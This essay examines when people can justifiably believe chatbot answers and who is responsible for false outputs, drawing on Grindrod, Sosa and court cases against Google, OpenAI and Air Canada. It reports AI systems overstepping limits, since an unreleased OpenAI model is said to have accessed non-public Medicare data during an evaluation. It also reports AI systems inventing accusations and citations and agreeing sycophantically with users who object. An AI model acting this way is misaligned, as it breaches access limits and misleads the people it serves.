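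Users of ordinary chatbots face the same problem with everyday questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, researchers asked them 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-established misinformation, but several gave the correct date for England's last major football trophy on some days and a wrong one on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, regards the tone as the main problem, because correct and outdated answers sound equally confident.

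### Grindrod's tests applied to a chatbot

Grindrod's four tests of a successful belief don't depend on what its source believes, so they apply to chatbots whether or not chatbots know anything. The test of whether a belief is a good reason for action is as weak here as it was for the jam warning, since people can be right to act on an answer they only half believe.

Reliability is harder to assess for a chatbot than for a traffic app. Sosa requires that an instrument not easily deliver any falsehood in its field. The field of Google Maps is fairly clear, but a general chatbot answers questions on many unrelated subjects. If its field is everything people ask it, it clearly fails Sosa's condition. It may pass within a narrower field, such as well-known facts that haven't changed for years, but nobody designed it for that field in particular, and it also answers questions outside it. Users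 therefore have to decide for themselves where the field ends. Several of the errors in Full Fact's examples concerned things that had changed recently, which suggests one place to draw the boundary.

Change over time also affects sensitivity. Suppose that in June 2026 a user asked a chatbot with no web access who the prime minister was, and it correctly answered Starmer. If Starmer had resigned the week before, the chatbot would have given the same answer, so the user's belief was true but insensitive. A belief from a chatbot that platypuses are mammals is probably sensitive, because if biologists had never classed them as mammals, textbooks and websites would have been different, and a model trained on them would probably have answered differently.

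### Seven right answers out of ten

Grindrod's argument that the traffic jam warning is safe relies on the premise that Google Maps would have produced the same warning again from the same data. Chatbots usually pick their words partly by chance, so this premise doesn't hold for them.

Suppose the speed limit on a side street is 20 mph. A driver asks for the limit from a chatbot that answers correctly in seven runs out of ten and says "30 mph" in the other three. He happens to get the right answer and believes it.

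Oddly, this belief may be safe by Grindrod's definition. It would be unsafe if there were a nearby possibility in which the driver believes that the limit is 20 mph and it isn't. In the three unlucky runs he believes that the limit is 30, so those runs don't make his belief that it is 20 unsafe. In the runs where he believes it is 20, he is right, because sampling a different word doesn't change the limit. His belief is therefore safe as long as the council was in no danger of choosing another limit.

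But the chatbot fails Sosa's condition, because it could easily give a false answer to the question he asked. The driver probably doesn't know the speed limit. His belief still counts as safe because the definition considers only the proposition he believes and ignores false beliefs he could have formed in its place. The same problem arises in mathematics. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether 221 is prime, and correctly concludes that it isn't, holds a belief that could not have been false. Philosophers such as Duncan Pritchard have therefore revised the definition, so that a belief is safe only if the person couldn't easily have formed any false belief in the same way. The driver's belief is unsafe by that standard, and Grindrod's account needs the revision to cover chatbots.

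Asking again can help. If the runs are independent and the driver goes by the majority answer, he is right 84% of the time with five runs and 95% of the time with fifteen. A developer could get much the same effect by setting the temperature so low that the chatbot nearly always gives its most likely answer. However, both methods make things worse when the most likely answer is wrong. If only three runs in ten are right, the majority of fifteen is right only 5% of the time, and a driver who sees eleven of the fifteen answers agree will be more confident in the mistake. Agreement between runs shows what the model tends to answer, but the driver still needs some reason to think that it tends to be right about speed limits.

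### Answers that cite web pages

Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, so users can still rely on human testimony. If the driver follows the chatbot's link and reads on the council's website that the limit is 20 mph, he is relying on the council, as he would be with the search results that Grindrod left out of his account.

If he doesn't follow the link, he is relying on the chatbot to report the page correctly. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test that distinguishes citing a source that doesn't exist from citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. On research questions, web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's rate of the first error from 38.6% to 7%, and of the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. Today's rates may be lower, since the questions came from demanding subjects and Anthropic has since released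 stronger models, but a working link is still weak evidence that the sentence beside it is true.

Sometimes a model produces a claim that no person has made. In August, Full Fact asked Gemini how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, and it answered 12,210. TRT Haber explains that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 people who arrived in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. People had testified to both of the original figures, but nobody had testified to 12,210, so a user who believed it would have held a computational belief.

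A chatbot can also give users an argument they can check, which neither a thermometer nor a search engine provides. Anyone who reads Gemini's calculation carefully can find the mistake. Someone who already knows what makes an animal a mammal can judge for herself an explanation of why platypuses qualify. Her belief then rests on her own reasoning, so the chatbot's reliability hardly matters. This works only for claims that can be supported by what the user already knows, so it won't help the driver with a speed limit.

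### A third category

One response to these differences is to say that chatbots are neither instruments nor witnesses and to put their output in its own category, as Freiman does with "AI-testimony". He wants to keep the usual view that only humans can give testimony in the full sense, partly because people can be objects of trust in a way that machines can't.

Such a category is worth having because philosophers who write about instruments mostly ask whether the device works and whether the user can read it. These questions leave out the user's ability to examine a chatbot's answer, notice a contradiction, and ask about it.

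But the category doesn't settle when a user is justified in believing what she reads. The answers "20 mph" and "30 mph" both meet all of Freiman's conditions. One of those conditions, that the output seems to the user like a person's, may be a reason for more caution, because it encourages her to trust the answer as she would a human speaker's, and people often hesitate when they are unsure. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on AI and testimony, calls proposals like his the "revisionary stance", since they revise existing concepts to suit AI or invent new ones. It also explores modelling AIs as testifiers. Whatever we call the output, the user needs some grounds for thinking that the chatbot is right about the kind of question she asked.

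### What the user contributes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, examine what those grounds could be. They start from "computational reliabilism", Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's theory that people can be justified in believing the results of a system nobody fully understands if the system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt doubt that current language models have beliefs, but they note that this doesn't affect the theory, which is about the beliefs of the people who use the models.

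They object that reliability depends on the user as well as the system, because her own thinking is part of how she forms her belief. If a robot's camera labels an object "door, 100%", a newcomer may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will look again. The same label can therefore be part of a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another.

This applies to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 about settled matters and 20 about recent events. It gets 95% of the first group right and half of the second. A user who believes every answer ends up with 86 true beliefs out of 100. A user who accepts only the answers on settled matters, and looks up the rest elsewhere, gets 76 true beliefs out of 80 from the chatbot, or 95%. The second user gets more reliable beliefs from the same chatbot because she limits her trust to a bounded field,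 a limit the chatbot itself lacked.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how reliable a process has to be depends on what is at stake. A common example in philosophy is a man who remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and so puts off paying in a cheque. If little depends on the cheque, most people would say that he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they would want him to check first. Some philosophers reply that he knows just as much in both cases and that only the consequences of a mistake differ. On either view, a user has reason to check what a chatbot says about a medicine before relying on it.

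Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The certifiers would have access to the developers' main design choices and the problems the developers foresaw. Their example is a robot that maps radiation for the police. Its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects, so an officer in a contaminated laboratory has to know that the map may miss some of the radiation there. Certifiers would check both the robot and the officers' training.

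General chatbots fit this scheme badly because they have no fixed task and anyone can use them, whereas the robot has one task and a few trained users. Full Fact's daily questions and the AA-Omniscience test cover part of what a certifier would check, but they test the chatbot without its users, and the results may not apply to other subjects or to the next version of the model. Even if a certificate accurately stated that a chatbot is right 95% of the time on a fixed list of questions, the driver would still have to judge whether a speed limit in Chelsea is the sort of thing on the list.

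## Who is responsible when an output is false

Even a driver who is careful about which answers he accepts will sometimes accept a false one and get stuck in traffic. If a colleague wrongly told him the road was clear, he can ask her the next morning why she said so, and blame her if she was lying or careless. Grindrod argues that nobody can be blamed in this way when an app misleads the driver. He calls this an epistemic responsibility gap, where "epistemic" means "concerning knowledge and belief".

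### How the gap arises

Grindrod models his argument on one that Andreas Matthias gave in 2004 about moral responsibility. In Grindrod's summary, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for what an instrument does only if she controls how it operates.
2. A programmer who writes out a computer's instructions controls it. When a company sells the computer with a manual explaining how it works, control and responsibility pass to the buyer.
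3. A learning algorithm adjusts its own settings in ways too complex for people to follow, so often nobody directly controls a particular output.
4. Nobody is then responsible for that output.

Two police forces illustrate the conclusion. In Darlington, Officer Euan decides a suspect is low risk and releases him on bail, and the man reoffends. Euan has to justify his decision or accept some blame. In Hartlepool, the force leaves such decisions to HART, a learning algorithm that uses years of police records to estimate whether a suspect will reoffend. HART makes the same mistake. In each town, a senior officer has what Grindrod calls background responsibility for giving the job to Euan or to HART. But Grindrod thinks nobody in Hartlepool is responsible in the way Euan is, because the senior officer there didn't control the particular decision.

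The colleague and Google Maps differ in the same way. The driver has background responsibility for choosing to rely on either of them. The colleague is also responsible for what she told him, but nobody has an equivalent responsibility in the Google Maps case. Grindrod explains the difference by quoting the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A rational being tries to fit its beliefs to its evidence, and it has some control over how well it does this. Someone who takes its word relies on it to have done this properly. A reliable instrument merely "operates according to the laws of nature", so it has no such responsibilities.

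Matthias is concerned with people's control over the algorithm, while Goldberg is concerned with a source's control over its own beliefs. A mercury thermometer has no beliefs to control, but people understand and control how it works. A responsibility gap exists only if the source is unable to answer for its output and no human is in a position to answer in its place. The gap could therefore close if people gained enough control over the algorithm, or if the algorithm became able to answer for itself.

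The Hartlepool story also simplifies real policing. Grindrod notes that Durham's police used HART only to advise officers. An officer who releases a suspect on HART's advice has made the decision and has to justify it, just as Euan does. If his whole justification is that HART rated the suspect low risk, something is still missing, though partly because the officer stopped using his own judgement.

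### Whether experts can explain the error

Grindrod also argues that someone who knows how the mercury rises in a thermometer is entirely responsible for the beliefs she forms by reading it. Most people who use GPS don't understand it, but if the readings seem wrong, they can turn to people in their community who do. Grindrod argues that users of a learning algorithm can't do this, because nobody understands exactly how it works.

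Researchers can now read and edit a model's activations, which restores part of what Grindrod thought users had lost. If a GPS expert explains that tall buildings reflected the signal, the user learns why her reading was wrong and where to expect more errors. Similarly, researchers have discovered that a familiar name can stop a model from declining a question, which gives users a reason to be careful when they ask a chatbot for details about well-known people.

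But explaining a type of error doesn't establish what caused a particular one. That would require examining the model's activations in that conversation, which only the company can do for most commercial chatbots. The driver who got a wrong speed limit can't have an independent engineer investigate the error, the way he could with a faulty speedometer.

The fallback also requires less understanding than Grindrod suggests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and their patients could turn to people who had studied its effects. Experts who have tested a chatbot thoroughly could likewise tell users which subjects it gets wrong, even if they couldn't explain why. When a chatbot works from web pages, an engineer can often find the error by comparing the answer with the pages. Opacity is a much more serious obstacle when the false claim came from the weights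 alone, because there is no source to compare it with.

### What companies answer for

The word "background" understates a company's responsibility. In the example of the cancer scans, a hospital that chooses the lenient setting can expect most of its positive results to be false alarms. It doesn't control which patients get them, but it chose the setting that produces them. It should be able to justify that choice and tell patients what a positive result means. Likewise, a dog's owner who lets it off the lead knowing it chases cyclists is to blame when it knocks one over, even though she can't control its every move. The first step of Matthias's argument therefore seems too strict, because people can be responsible for harm they could foresee and prevent without controlling the particular event.

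A company can become responsible for an output once someone points out that it is false. A regional court in Hamburg took this position in an order of September 2025. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), Google's AI-generated search overview had invented harsh customer criticism of a business, and Google ignored the business's request to remove it. The court ordered Google to stop showing the criticism. It required Google to act once an affected party had shown that a statement was false, but did not hold the company liable for every error.

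In May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google more directly responsible for its AI overviews, which had linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. The published headnotes of the judgment, LG München I (2026), classify the overviews as Google's own content rather than as search results. Sonntagsblatt's *Landgericht München* reports that, in the court's view, only Google has influence over the AI service and its algorithms, and Google can check the overviews at least by comparing them with the web pages they draw on. The court added that nobody needs AI overviews to use the internet, which suggests that a company unable to check them may have to stop offering them.

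Google replied that users could check the linked pages themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) reports that the court rejected this defence. It also argues that an AI company could be liable in the United States. American law protects online services from liability for what other people post, but the post argues that this protection doesn't cover a company whose own program creates the false accusation.

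The Munich court used "control" more broadly than Matthias does, as did a copyright judgment against the operators of a language model. According to that judgment's headnotes in the state database Gesetze Bayern (2025), the operators are liable for the model's outputs because they control the act. Control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but a simple prompt isn't enough. The database lists an appeal. Matthias could object, probably correctly, that nobody at Google could have predicted the sentence about the publishers, but Google didn't have to predict it, or understand the network that produced it, to compare it with its sources.

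A regional court in Aachen adopted the Munich court's reasoning on 24 September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case, which was about a doctor who had recently left a university hospital. Google's AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes that all concerned another former professor. The doctor explained the mistake to Google on the day he learned of it, but Google declined to act. The court prohibited the statements and said that Google could easily have checked them by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI.

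That is poor advice because models often agree with a user who objects without offering evidence. Google's AI might therefore also have agreed with a doctor who really had been convicted. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a much better check.

German courts don't all agree. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that in a trademark dispute in June 2026, a Berlin court treated AI overviews as a new format for search results, not as Google's own statements. The overview in that case accurately repeated what other sites said, so the court didn't have to consider an invented connection. Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule, and can still challenge the Aachen order, which the court issued without first hearing from the company.

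### Liability and blame

All three orders against Google required it to stop showing the statements. Under the doctrine that the Aachen court applied, a company can be responsible for an infringement without being at fault, so such an order doesn't imply that anyone deserves blame. Legal liability determines who has to stop doing something or pay for it, whereas answerability in Grindrod's sense requires someone who formed a belief, told it to another person, and can be criticised for doing either badly. A company can therefore be liable for a false output even when no one is answerable for it in this sense.

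The German cases also differ from Grindrod's because they concern people and businesses that an AI described falsely, whereas his driver is harmed by believing what an app shows him. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is closer to Grindrod's case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website indicated that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to Toronto and back and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this.

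Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and had carelessly made an untrue statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. The tribunal found that Moffatt had shown all of this, reasoning that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

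The tribunal learned nothing about how the chatbot worked, though people often cite the case as a precedent for AI. Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been displaying an answer that an employee had written, in which case there was no gap in Grindrod's sense. Air Canada would have been liable either way, because the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on what produced the words.

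In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court decided in May 2025 that OpenAI wasn't liable for a false output. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasons at length. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up and had seen OpenAI's warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Riehl established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was false and, according to ABA Journal, never published it. Nobody had formed a belief about Walters from ChatGPT's output, so the case gives little guidance on what a company owes to someone who believes a false output.

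Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence that OpenAI had taken less care than a reasonable publisher would, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk. The court found no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false, as quoted in commentary from AEI, an American think tank. The court was concerned with what people at the company knew, so a probe showing that ChatGPT internally marked the accusation as false would not alone have met this test.

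Goldman remarks that if warnings like OpenAI's are enough to defeat such claims, there is no point in bringing more. Warnings matter less to answerability than to legal liability. A colleague who begins every sentence with "I could be wrong" is still to blame for advising people about a road she hasn't looked at. And a driver who has read a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes still doesn't know which of its answers to check.

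A Delaware court has since left open what effect warnings have. Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's AI falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). In July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the suit and said she needed more evidence about which warnings users saw. She did not find Google liable. By June, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) had counted only nine claims of this kind in American courts.

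Starbuck's evidence includes an output in which Google's AI stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't rely on the AI for this while calling it unreliable about everything else. The judge allowed the allegation because it was at least possible that the system had tracked its users and reported the number correctly, which is a lenient standard for an early stage of a case. A person's confession is good evidence because she normally knows what she did. A chatbot without access to Google's usage records would have no way to count its users, and if it did have access, the records themselves would be better evidence.

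A newer lawsuit is closer to Grindrod's example of the driver. Proto Thema's *ChatGPT* reports that Klaus Elmfelt, a 60-year-old Danish man, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in early November 2026. He says ChatGPT assured him that Danish law let him withhold his rent without risking eviction. He stopped paying and lost his home three months later. No court has yet judged his claims. If they are true, he formed a false computational belief about something he badly needed to get right, and no lawyer had given him the advice.

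### OpenAI's apology in Sydney

A company can answer for an AI system outside court as well. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that on 18 June, one of OpenAI's unreleased models gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while looking for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address.

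The case concerns an action rather than a false statement, but it illustrates what people at a company can answer for. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained the delay by saying that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and he admitted that this wasn't good enough. Euan owes the same kind of answer for his decision. Staff had made a judgement, and the committee could criticise their reasons for it. Kwon described the breach itself as accidental.

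Grindrod's view fits this contrast well, since OpenAI's staff controlled how the company responded but not the model's particular steps. But they were responsible for much more than choosing to build the model. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and had alerted the government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If the company could have monitored its models this way in June, it was also partly responsible for not catching the first breach sooner.

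### Whether a model with beliefs would answer for itself

Even if a chatbot has beliefs, that isn't enough to make it responsible for falsely telling the driver that the King's Road is clear. A two-year-old believes that her toy is in the box, and nobody blames her for failing to check. On Goldberg's account, she would also need rational control over her beliefs to be responsible. He contrasts this control with the laws of nature, but that contrast alone can't exclude machines, because human brains are subject to those laws too. It seems more important whether the source can notice that its evidence is weak and do something about it.

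A chatbot with a traffic service has the opportunity to do this, because it can look up the road before answering. The evidence that models use such opportunities well is mixed. In one of the experiments on stated confidence, some models' confidence had almost no relation to whether they searched for an answer. This would be careless in a person, but it is careless in a model only if the model could have recognised that it should search. If low confidence plays no part in the decision to search, that suggests the model couldn't. A model would have a much better claim to rational control if it usually searched when it was unsure and corrected itself when it found that it had skipped a check.

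Some philosophers would also require that the chatbot have something to lose, as Butlin and Viebahn do for assertion. This seems unnecessary for being at fault. If the colleague misled the driver on her last day before retiring, he can't damage her standing at work, but she was still careless. Having something to lose matters more for whether blame does any good. A colleague who hears that the driver spent an hour in traffic will probably look more carefully before advising anyone again. A chatbot may apologise and be more careful for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. So even if the instance held the belief, and therefore made the mistake, the next driver benefits only if the developers act on the complaint.

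A chatbot that could answer for its mistakes would therefore only partly close Grindrod's gap, and it wouldn't relieve the company of legal liability. Employers often have to pay for their employees' mistakes at work, even though the employees have beliefs and can answer for themselves.
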